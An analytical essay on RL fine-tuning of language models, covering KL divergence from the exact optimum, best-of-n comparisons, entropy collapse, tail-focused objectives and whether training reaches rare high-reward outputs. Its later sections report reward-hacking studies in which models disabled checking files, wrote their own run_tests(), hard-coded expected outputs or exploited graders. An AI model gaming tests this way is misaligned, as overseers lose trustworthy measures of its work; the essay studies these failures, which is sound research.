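Trained policies ended very far from the target only on the 15-token gap task. Part of DPG's lead there comes from its training data, because DPG learned from exact samples of the target and PPO only from its own answers. A separate comparison on toxic stories isolates this effect. Replacing approximate samples of the target with the same number of exact ones reduced DPG's KL(π‖π*) from 2.35 to 1.51 nats. Training samples can therefore matter as much as the choice between PPO and DPG.

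These experiments measure the distance from the exact optimum directly, but they cover an easy case. The models are small, the answers have at most 20 tokens, and the story and review tasks use a single prompt each. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it can never exceed 0, let alone reach 1,000. This means the exact optimum can make an output at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under the base model. The estimates of KL(π*‖π) for stories and reviews rest on 2,000 exact samples, so they would probably miss a group of outputs that holds less than 1/2,000 of the exact optimum's probability. In the spike example at β = 40, the group would be impossible to miss, but rejection sampling would need about a billion answers to produce one exact sample.

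*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a later paper by the same group, measured a related quantity, the total probability of outputs containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate this probability exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced it quickly at first and then barely at all, because the policies had almost stopped sampling such outputs. A method that used a second model to search for low-reward outputs reduced it much further, yet all methods earned nearly the same average reward.

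The identity explains this. If a policy writes bad outputs once in 10,000 answers and the exact optimum writes them once in a million, the difference adds only about 0.0004 nats to KL(π‖π*). The experiment concerns low-reward outputs, which training should make rarer, whereas the spike has a high reward. But in both cases the training objective hardly changes with the probability of outputs that the policy almost never writes.

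### Reward per nat: RL against best-of-n

The exact optimum also has the highest reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy. The identity gives the size of the advantage. If a policy earns the same expected reward as the exact optimum for some β, subtracting the two scores leaves

KL(π‖π0) − KL(π*‖π0) = KL(π‖π*).

A policy's distance from that exact optimum is therefore its KL divergence, in nats, beyond the minimum for its reward. Comparing a trained policy with a method known to be close to optimal gives an estimate of this distance without computing Z.

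Best-of-n sampling, a natural comparison for trained policies, draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared it with PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models. They describe RL as "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n, both in raising true utility and in reaching the point where it declines. Without a KL penalty, the PPO policy's KL divergence from the base policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

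By the identity, PPO's extra nats are its distance from the exact optimum. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as expected if the penalty moved the policy closer to the exact optimum. The penalty did not measurably improve true utility at a given divergence, so the extra proxy reward was mostly error. They caution that this result may depend on the settings of their PPO runs, nearly all of which had no penalty.

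They also warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the KL without raising the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour and add little KL. The low-KL policy from the spike example is an extreme case of such a targeted change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true utility. The formula describes how quality changes with distance from the base policy, but not how far a policy is from the exact optimum.

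If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, best-of-n has a KL divergence at most about 0.023 nats higher than the exact optimum with the same expected reward. That largest gap occurs at n = 3, and at n = 1,000 the gap is less than a millionth of a nat. Khalaf and colleagues studied a variant, Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, so that there is always an answer. In their numerical comparison under the same assumption, the gap was never more than 0.007 nats.

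Khalaf and colleagues argue that the assumption loses little generality, because one can replace each reward with its rank among the base policy's answers. But the result does not carry over to other reward distributions, because best-of-n depends only on rank, while the exact optimum for the original reward depends on size. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and the exact optimum gains 3.44 at the same divergence. The gap is small enough that best-of-n remains a reasonable yardstick for ordinary reward models.

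The comparison with best-of-n is misleading for the spike. If ordinary rewards differ slightly, best-of-1,000 again has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Its 1,000 draws include the spike once in a million attempts, which adds 0.001 to the expected reward. The exact optimum with the same KL divergence produces the spike in about 31% of its answers and has an expected reward of about 315. A PPO run that never found the spike could therefore appear close to optimal relative to best-of-n while missing nearly all the available reward.

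Gao and colleagues' runs show no sign of such an output. They extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the proxy reward kept rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as it would if the reward were normally distributed. Their data therefore provide little evidence about outputs much rarer than one in 60,000.

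## Do entropy collapse and limited exploration keep training away from the tail?

A run of a million answers has a 0.1% chance of sampling the spike only if the policy's answers stay as varied as the base policy's. Reinforcement learning usually reduces that variety, often within the first few dozen steps, an effect called entropy collapse. Entropy collapse generally makes a rare output harder to find, but it can also leave a policy stuck on one it found early.

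### Entropy per token and per answer

A language model chooses each token from a probability distribution. The entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens a. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. Papers on entropy collapse usually report the average over all tokens in many answers. An average of 0.25 nats is what a model would have if every token were a choice between two options with probabilities of 93% and 7%.

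The entropy of a whole answer uses the same formula, applied to complete answers instead of tokens, and equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the answer. At 0.25 nats per token, 1,000-token answers have an entropy of 250 nats, the same as an even choice among about 10¹⁰⁸ answers. At 0.025 nats per token, the entropy is 25 nats, the same as an even choice among 72 billion.

Neither quantity is very informative about the spike, which at its base probability contributes only about 0.00000002 nats to the whole-answer entropy. Entropy measures the spread of ordinary answers, and a fall in entropy affects the spike only if the narrowing changes the spike's probability.

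### Why sampling narrows

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt and three of them score above the group's average. The update raises the probability of those three. Since probabilities sum to one, the other answers together lose probability, including good answers that the policy did not sample. The next batch contains more answers like the three, and the next update reinforces them again. An answer that is no longer sampled cannot be reinforced directly, however high it would score.

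Petrenko and colleagues derive a formula for this effect on a single token choice. If tokens share no parameters, one policy-gradient update changes the entropy by an amount proportional to

−E_a[ π(a) · A(a) · (log π(a) + H) ],

where A(a) is the token's advantage. The last bracket is positive for tokens with a probability above e^(−H) and negative for rarer ones. In a choice between 93% and 7%, the dividing line lies at 78%, so rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. Common tokens dominate the samples, and a good base policy already favours answers that score well, so the updates that lower entropy usually outweigh the others.

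*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this account on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. Entropy collapsed quickly when models were trained only on correct answers and stayed high when they were trained only on wrong ones. The paper's formula, which is similar to the one above, predicted the actual changes in entropy with a correlation of about 0.4 on three models. An estimate based on an earlier 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, which attributed collapse to the covariance between advantages and log-probabilities, had a correlation near zero. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is the same for every prompt in a batch. However, their paper proposes a competing method, and a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

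### How fast entropy falls

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. Average token entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps, and soon came close to zero. Those 50 steps contain only 12,800 answers, so most of the varied sampling took place in a small part of the training run.

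Petrenko and colleagues measured a similar decline in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. On tool-use tasks and competition mathematics, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy over a run. RLOO, which makes a single update on each batch, removed considerably less. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also found that repeated updates on the same data speed up the collapse. Their models had learned long chains of reasoning before the reinforcement learning began. Larger batches and larger groups of answers had little effect on the entropy, but a higher sampling temperature had a large effect early in training.

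The papers disagree about whether a single update per batch helps. Xu and colleagues found almost identical entropy curves for GRPO with eight updates per batch and with one. Their single-update version kept GRPO's normalized advantages and used a learning rate 2.8 times higher, while RLOO does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so the comparisons differ in more than the number of updates.

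Part of the reported collapse may also come from the 16-bit rounding error described earlier, which holds back rare tokens most. After Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under the DAPO algorithm rose instead of collapsing on the same task. DAPO lets a token's probability rise more per batch than it can fall. So although collapse is common, following the policy gradient does not always cause it.

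He and colleagues report that faster entropy collapse generally went with lower test scores. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the two GRPO variants had the lowest entropy and the highest training reward, but neither had the best test accuracy. A collapsed policy can therefore still earn a high training reward.

### What changes when a model supplies the reward

All of these measurements come from tasks where a program checks whether the answer is right. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, used a learned reward model instead. They trained two language models for three rounds with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, and the reward model chose the better answer in each pair. In the final round, 84.2% of the plain DPO policy's four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% for three versions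 trained to explore more. These figures compare the methods only at the end of training, so they do not measure how much the policies narrowed during training.

There is reason to expect a learned reward to push the policy towards collapse at least as strongly as a right-or-wrong reward does. With a right-or-wrong reward, the narrowing slows once the policy succeeds, because a group of answers that are all correct produces no gradient. Nearly every group still produces a gradient under a learned reward, and GRPO's normalization makes tiny differences in score count as much as large ones.

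The KL penalty counteracts entropy collapse. At a large enough β, it stops the policy from abandoning answers that score nearly as well as the best one. The penalty is more common in preference training than in mathematics training, and He and colleagues left it out because it held back their later stages of training. Measurements on mathematics problems without a penalty may therefore overstate the collapse in a typical RLHF run.

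### Collapse usually makes the spike harder to find

Petrenko and colleagues describe a common view of post-training as lowering the temperature of a base policy that already ranks answers well. This view gives a rough estimate of the effect on the spike. Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Two options with probabilities of 93% and 7% move to 99.4% and 0.6%, and the entropy falls by 86%, close to the loss they measured under GRPO.

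Suppose that the spike contains three tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each, and that its other tokens are nearly certain. Halving the temperature lowers the probability of each of the three to about one in a million and that of the whole spike from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻¹⁸. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 answers each would have a 0.026% chance of sampling the spike if the policy stayed at π0. If the spike's probability fell to 10⁻¹⁸ after step 50, the chance would be 0.0013%, nearly all of it from the first 50 steps.

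The same narrowing can make a different kind of spike more likely. If a 100-token spike has the most likely token at every position, each with a probability of about 81%, its base probability is also 10⁻⁹. If each position has only one alternative token, halving the temperature raises each token's probability to about 95% and the whole answer's to 0.6%, nearly six million times its base probability. A developer could have found such a string beforehand by always taking the most likely token. Collapse therefore protects a policy from errors that depend on unlikely tokens but can expose it to errors in its most typical text.

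In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) show experimentally how much of the upper tail ordinary training can lose. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was 0 for a rewrite that failed any test and, for a correct one, its speed relative to the original, so a copy of the input received 1. At the start of training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

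Policies trained with GRPO and RLOO converged on copying the input. More than 98% of their answers became correct, the average reward settled just below 1, and entropy fell by one to two orders of magnitude. Even the best of 1,024 answers was on average no faster than the original program.

The faster rewrites were far more common than the spike. If they were spread evenly over the problems, 29% of the groups of 16 answers would have contained one at the start. The policy still stopped producing them because the plain gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its current probability. If a faster rewrite had doubled the speed, the gradient would initially have pushed the policy nearly five times as strongly towards copying as towards faster code. Once copying dominated, the policy stopped sampling anything that could outscore copying.

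### Collapse can lock in an error

Suppose a run does sample the spike in its first 50 steps. As calculated earlier, a single batch of clipped updates could in principle raise the probability of a 100-token spike from 10⁻⁹ to about 8%. At that probability, 49% of groups of eight answers contain the spike, and GRPO reinforces it in every group that also contains other answers, so the policy soon writes almost nothing else.

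Leaving that state is harder than entering it. Suppose that the policy writes the spike in 99.99% of its answers when a developer corrects the reward model. Only about one group of eight in 1,250 would contain any other answer. In the remaining groups, all the answers are identical and get the same reward, so they produce no gradient from the reward. Training would need many batches to sample an alternative it could reinforce.

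Petrenko and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained models on mathematics and then on tool use, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while models that had kept their entropy continued to learn. Both stages used sound rewards, so the result is about a general loss of flexibility, and applying it to a corrected reward model is an inference.

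A collapsed policy is more likely to get stuck on common errors than on the spike. If 1% of a policy's answers contain some phrase that the reward model overrates, nearly every batch includes examples, and the loop can start at any early step. Collapse then makes the phrase common, which can displace answers that have higher true utility but that the policy wrote less often.

### The exact optimum keeps its variety

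Under the formula π0 · exp(U/β)/Z, two outputs with the same reward keep their base proportions, because the exponential multiplies both by the same factor. If a prompt has 1,000 equally likely top-reward answers, the exact optimum still produces them equally often. A collapsed policy may produce only one. That adds log(1000) ≈ 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the training objective by 0.28 at β = 0.04. With rewards of 0 and 1, this drop is noticeable but small enough that an imperfect optimizer could leave it uncorrected.

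The exact optimum can itself have low entropy, so low entropy alone does not show that a policy has missed it. At β = 0.04, one answer among the 1,000 needs to score only 0.28 more than the others to receive half the probability under the exact optimum. In the spike example at β = 40, the exact optimum is nearly deterministic. Relative to the base policy, the exact optimum always raises the probability of the highest-reward outputs by the largest factor, while a collapsed policy may concentrate on whatever the early batches reinforced.

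*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a clean example of collapse in a bandit problem with 50 options. The policy started with equal probabilities, and the rewards had three separate peaks. Training ran for 4,000 steps with 32 samples each, or about 2,560 samples per option. GRPO's objective included a penalty, with a weight of 1, on KL divergence from the policy that generated the samples, and the theoretical optimum of this objective also had three peaks. The GRPO policy still ended with almost all its probability on one option. A method that trains the policy to match the optimal distribution directly recovered all three peaks on the same schedule.

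No option in this bandit was rare, and the budget was ample, so scarce sampling cannot explain the failure. The bandit has no language model or extreme reward, and its penalty does not measure drift from a fixed base policy. Still, GRPO fell well short of a known optimum on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### Methods that keep the policy varied

The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but a fixed bonus is hard to tune. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps with a bonus weight of 0.01. Their own method multiplies token updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the two effects cancel. For example, λ is 0.5 if the updates that lower entropy are three times as strong in total. With this method, entropy stayed steady and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks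 reached 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch. Xu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on those same benchmarks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Petrenko and colleagues instead change the advantage. One version of their method adds an amount to each token's advantage in proportion to how unlikely the token was. At its strongest setting, a token whose log-probability is 10 nats below the average gets 1.5 times its usual reward when the answer does well and half its usual penalty when the answer does badly. A controller strengthens the adjustment whenever entropy falls below its initial level.

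Li and colleagues use exploration bonuses to try to make the policy write answers that it would otherwise rarely produce. They cite a theoretical result that passive sampling can need a number of answers exponential in 1/β. In the spike example, an output with reward U can hold half of the exact optimum's probability even if its base probability is as low as e^(−U/β). Finding it by chance would then take about e^(U/β) samples, which is about one billion at β = 48.3 and U = 1,000.

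Earlier methods added a bonus to the reward model's training objective, equal to the highest KL-penalized objective value any policy could reach with that reward model. Li and colleagues prove that this bonus is constant under the standard KL penalty, so it does not change the resulting policies. Their General Exploratory Bonus instead depends directly on the current policy's probabilities. In its simplest form, it is larger when the policy gives less probability to answers that the reference model already writes. They apply it only to the rejected answer in each pair, so that it does not lower the probability of the preferred one.

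A harder test used about 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, plain DPO solved an average of 56.9% of the problems across three benchmark sets, and the three versions of the bonus solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. A model that fails a problem twice may still have a 20% or 30% chance of solving it on each attempt, so the test covers answers that are much more common than the spike.

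### Raising the upper tail directly

Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), the method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, replaces the expected reward as the objective. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let p(τ) be the probability that an answer scores above a threshold τ. The expected reward is the area under p(τ). TailRL maximizes the area under its logarithm:

∫ log p(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

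The derivative of log p is 1/p, so an increase in a small probability counts for more than an equal increase in a large one. If only one answer in 10,000 scores above some threshold, an increase in that probability has 10,000 times the weight it has in the expected reward. The gradient also equals the sum, over every k, of 1/k times the gradient of the expected highest score among k answers.

A training run cannot use the full weight, because it must estimate p from a group of samples. TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled answers that exceed it. Compared with an average, this gives reward that only one answer in a group of 16 earns 16 times as much weight relative to reward that all 16 share. After the method subtracts the group's mean, the largest extra weight on a very rare output is 15.

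The spike example shows how much this limit matters. We can rescale the rewards so that the spike earns 1 and everything else earns 0, and again use the plain gradient for a tabular policy.

| Objective | Time until the spike takes over |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 billion units |
| TailRL with groups of 16 | 67 million units |
| TailRL with exact tail probabilities | 22 units |

With exact probabilities, the factor 1/p cancels the factor that made rare outputs slow to learn. The spike's log odds then rise at a constant rate, as they do under the natural gradient. With groups of 16, most of that advantage disappears, and the policy still has to sample the spike before it can learn about it.

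The experiments cover rewards that are rare but reachable. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained small models to navigate mazes from starting points where between 0.01% and 1% of attempts found a shortest path. Near 0.01%, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, while TailRL succeeded with groups of 16. Attempts that missed the goal earned partial credit for getting closer, so the policy could improve gradually without first finding a perfect path. On the task of speeding up C++ programs, the policy trained with TailRL continued to produce risky rewrites and reached an average reward of 2.92. Its best answer out of 1,024 ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program.

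### If the upper tail is error

In these TailRL experiments, a high reward means a better answer, because the developer wants shorter paths and faster programs that pass their tests. The argument below about flawed rewards is inferred from the methods and their results, and none of the experiments described above tests it.

If the behaviour that starts at 0.01% in the maze experiment were instead a trick that the reward model overrates, and partial versions of the trick also earned partial credit, GRPO would protect the policy by failing to learn it. TailRL would learn the trick, leading to catastrophic Goodhart, because it has no information to distinguish a rare good answer from a rare error with the same score.

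Adding a KL penalty would not necessarily restore the protection. On the rescaled rewards, with β = 1, the exact optimal policy for expected reward writes the spike in about three of every billion answers. With the same penalty and TailRL's objective, computed from exact tail probabilities, the optimal policy would write it in 5.6% of answers, at a KL divergence of 0.94 nats. The logarithm in that objective heavily penalizes having no answers at a high reward level but adds little for having many. The resulting policy resembles the theorem's in that it produces a small share of extreme outputs and drifts little from the base policy.

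The isolated spike still does not lead to this outcome, because training is very unlikely to sample it. TailRL does not make the first sample any more likely, and preserving entropy can at best keep the spike's probability from falling below one in a billion. The concern is greater for the smooth tail, where runs of ordinary length do sample answers with large errors. A policy that keeps its variety continues to sample such answers throughout the run, and an objective weighted towards the tail reinforces each one more strongly than GRPO does.

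Unlike the other methods, exploration bonuses can produce answers that are then used to correct the reward model. In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, people compare new answers in each round, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons. If a bonus led the policy into a region where the reward model was wrong, the comparisons would help correct it, provided the labels were accurate. In their experiments, a fixed reward model rather than people chose the preferred answers, so any error in that model would have passed into the training data.

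Methods that hold entropy steady could also make it harder for an error to take over completely. If the spike came to dominate, entropy would approach zero, and a controller like that of Petrenko and colleagues would act to raise it. The same controller would miss a policy that writes the spike in one answer out of 1,000, because that policy's entropy would differ from the base policy's by only about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from the variation between batches.

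## Can training climb to outputs it would never sample at the start?

The spike has probability 10⁻⁹ under the base policy, but each later batch is sampled from the updated policy, so an output that no run would sample at step 1 can be common by step 500. Whether it becomes common depends on what lies between it and the outputs the policy already produces.

### Twenty choices

Suppose an answer involves 20 independent choices, such as whether each of 20 sentences contains a certain phrase, and the base policy has a 0.355 probability of making each choice the way the reward model favours. The probability that it makes all 20 this way is 0.355²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹, the same as for the spike. The complete combination scores 1,000. The reward model could add 50 for each favoured choice, or it could give 1,000 for the complete combination and 0 for everything else, as in the spike example.

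When each favoured choice earns 50 points, an average answer from the base policy contains about seven of them and scores 355. In a batch of 256 answers, about 91 make any given choice the favoured way, and they score 50 points more on average than the others. Training therefore gets a clear signal about every choice from the first batch. When only the complete combination earns points, 1,000 in total, all 256 answers in a batch almost always score zero.

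We can compare the speeds by giving each choice its own log odds and following the exact plain gradient. If p is the probability of each favoured choice, the derivative for one choice is 50 · p(1 − p) ≈ 11 when every choice counts. When only the combination counts, it is 1000 · p²⁰(1 − p) ≈ 0.0000007, about 18 million times smaller. The table shows a run with 50 points per choice, with time again measured as learning rate times number of steps.

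| Time | Probability of each choice | Probability of all 20 | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.355 | 1 in a billion | 355 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 in a million | 500 | 0.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.70 | 1 in 1,250 | 700 | 4.9 |
| 0.31 | 0.90 | 12% | 900 | 13.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.966 | 50% | 966 | 17.3 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, training takes roughly 130,000 units to reach the last row, even with exact gradients. A run that learns from samples would usually never start to improve.

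The two rewards can also combine, with a small reward for each choice leading training to the spike. Suppose that each favoured choice adds only 1 point, for a total of 20, perhaps because it makes the answer slightly better, and that the complete combination adds 1,000 points of pure error. The small reward moves the policy along the same path 50 times more slowly, so each choice reaches a probability of 0.7 after about six units. By then, a batch of 256 answers has an 18% chance of containing the complete combination, and the spike raises each choice's probability as strongly as the ordinary reward does.

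### How an update reaches answers that no one sampled

In the example, each choice has its own parameter and the policy samples every choice often. It is harder to raise the probability of rare tokens. In *Experience is the Best Teacher*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how one update affects a token the policy did not sample, assuming each token has its own logit. When the sampled token does badly, the unsampled tokens gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gains almost nothing.

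This calculation ignores that a language model writes all its answers with the same weights, so training on some prompts can change its answers to others. OpenAI reports an example in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Developers trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. They applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI adds that later training on the model's own answers probably reinforced the increase.

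EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, measured a larger spread when it trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on coding solutions that exploited flaws in the grader, then tested it on kinds of exploit absent from the training data. Four of these kinds never appeared in about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints. They made up 0.1% of attempts at the fourth checkpoint, 4% at the fifth, 33% at the sixth and 44% at the last. The training was supervised, so the model copied examples instead of pursuing a reward, and every test problem came with a hint that explained how to carry out the exploit. Still, outputs too rare to measure became common because training had reinforced similar ones.

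The same experiment shows how easily one can underestimate a behaviour's probability. At the first checkpoint, the researchers estimated an overall exploit rate of 3 in a billion by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. But about 10,000 direct samples contained two exploits. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, which the estimate did not count. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁹ may therefore be one of many that do the same thing, and their total probability is what matters for training.

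### Extreme outputs in 2019

Some of the earliest RLHF experiments reached outputs that the base model would almost never write. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction, using a sentiment classifier's log odds as the reward. Because they knew the reward function, they could estimate the exact optimum's reward by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them. After two million continuations, PPO was still well short of that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap. At larger KL divergences, the policies reached still higher rewards, but estimating the optimum there would have taken an impractical number of samples from the base model.

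Without a KL penalty, the policy stopped writing sentences. Two continuations of the same passage both contained "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's score changes gradually with the wording, so each step towards such text could raise the score a little.

In another case the text stayed fluent. During a code refactoring, the team accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest scores while the penalty still kept it close to natural language. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. Anyone reading the samples would have noticed, as the critic of the catastrophic Goodhart theorem expected, but the researchers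 were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

The paper does not report how often the base model wrote explicit text from innocent openings. A model trained on web pages and novels probably wrote it much more often than once in a billion continuations. The bug is therefore good evidence that training can turn an uncommon kind of output into the only kind, but weak evidence about spikes.

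### Hacks that reinforcement learning found unaided

Several experiments from 2026 tracked how the frequency of a reward hack changed from the start of training. The simplest is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training. Its researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded one word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

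| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays a hack, but its data do not include hacks rare enough to support this. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, one of which contained "Tuesday". At that rate, the first example turns up within about five steps. A word with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take nearly eight million steps on average to appear. Prime Intellect lists variation within a batch as one condition for hacking, and a run of 12,800 stories would almost never contain such a word.

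The reward for "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the story. Nine other words the researchers tracked shifted by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up 20. The researchers suggest that the model switched to a different kind of story in which a weekday fits.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the 20-choice example. The prompts listed several requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward combined a score for meeting them with a bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompts didn't mention. When the score was the average across the requirements, it rose from 0.67 to 0.95 during training. When an answer had to meet every requirement to score anything, the score stayed near 0, and the model took up "silver" sooner, at step 38 instead of step 58. With no gradual route to the intended reward, training amplified a rewarded feature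 that the policy already produced.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) logs 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with an average of about 59,000 answers per run. In the main setting, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt brought onset forward, which fits the idea that a run first has to find the hack. It measures onset in steps, however, and a step with 64 answers per prompt contains four times as many answers as one with 16, so the result does not show that the hack needed fewer samples.

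They also fitted a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt. In the simulator, hacks on one prompt can raise the chance of hacks on others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight unseen training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% from five real runs of each recipe. Both errors were exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This probably means that no run reached onset, because the paper records the final step as the onset for any run that doesn't.

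In a second setting, the reward model was a set of example tests printed in the prompt. At first, answers that passed the tests with a wrong but general algorithm were fairly common, and answers that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, plausibly because it works on almost any problem, so reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on others.

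### Hacks that had to be supplied first

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the actual task. The task was to combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target, and a model could cheat by editing the file that checked the formula or the file that stated the problem.

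Khalifa and colleagues then trained the six models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) were cheats. The models still hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, several had learned to cheat, and two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to. The examples also determined the kind of cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating without examples, computed some formula and changed the target to match. Qwen2.5-3B may have found this second cheat because it is only a small edit away from an honest attempt.

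In an earlier study of reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also told the model about the available hacks first, either in the system prompt or through synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses both methods for 500 GRPO steps on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Supplying the hack makes it common enough to study with little compute, but these experiments cannot measure how long the model would have taken to find it unaided.

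EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training models to hack with reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 does not generalize hacking from one problem to another, whereas supervised training suggested that GPT-OSS does so readily. If they are right, training could reach a rare output in one model family but not in another, even if both start with the same probability of producing it.

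How rare an output is depends on the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use this by showing the policy one of its failed answers and the criteria it missed, sampling a revision, and training on the best answer. On 500 medical questions, this produced more passing answers than ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts. Branching wherever the model was uncertain did worse than ordinary sampling. Revising failed answers this way would also help a model find answers that satisfy a flawed criterion.

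Results from small models may also understate how often hacks appear unaided in larger ones. Anthropic wrote in 2026, after security incidents involving its own models, that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

In the programming experiments, a hack earns the same reward as a correct answer, and in the word experiments it adds a fixed bonus. No output scores hundreds of times more than the others, so these experiments are evidence about whether training reaches rare outputs, but not about what it does with heavy-tailed rewards. Among the hacks that training amplified and whose starting rate was measured, the rarest began at about one in 640.

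### Where a climb ends

Even if training can climb to outputs it would never sample at the start, it may not reach the theorem's policy, which produces rare hacks at almost no KL divergence. It may instead raise reward through common features and end in ordinary overoptimization at a large KL divergence.

The 20-choice example with 50 points per choice supports this view. The base policy's scores have a mean of 355 and a standard deviation of 107, so 1,000 is six standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution also puts about one billionth of its probability beyond 1,000, so the tail is light even though the top score is very high and very rare. A policy can raise the expected reward by one point by making every favoured choice slightly more likely, which adds about 0.00004 nats of KL divergence. Writing the complete combination once in 645 answers raises the expected reward by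 the same amount but adds 0.02 nats, nearly 500 times as much.

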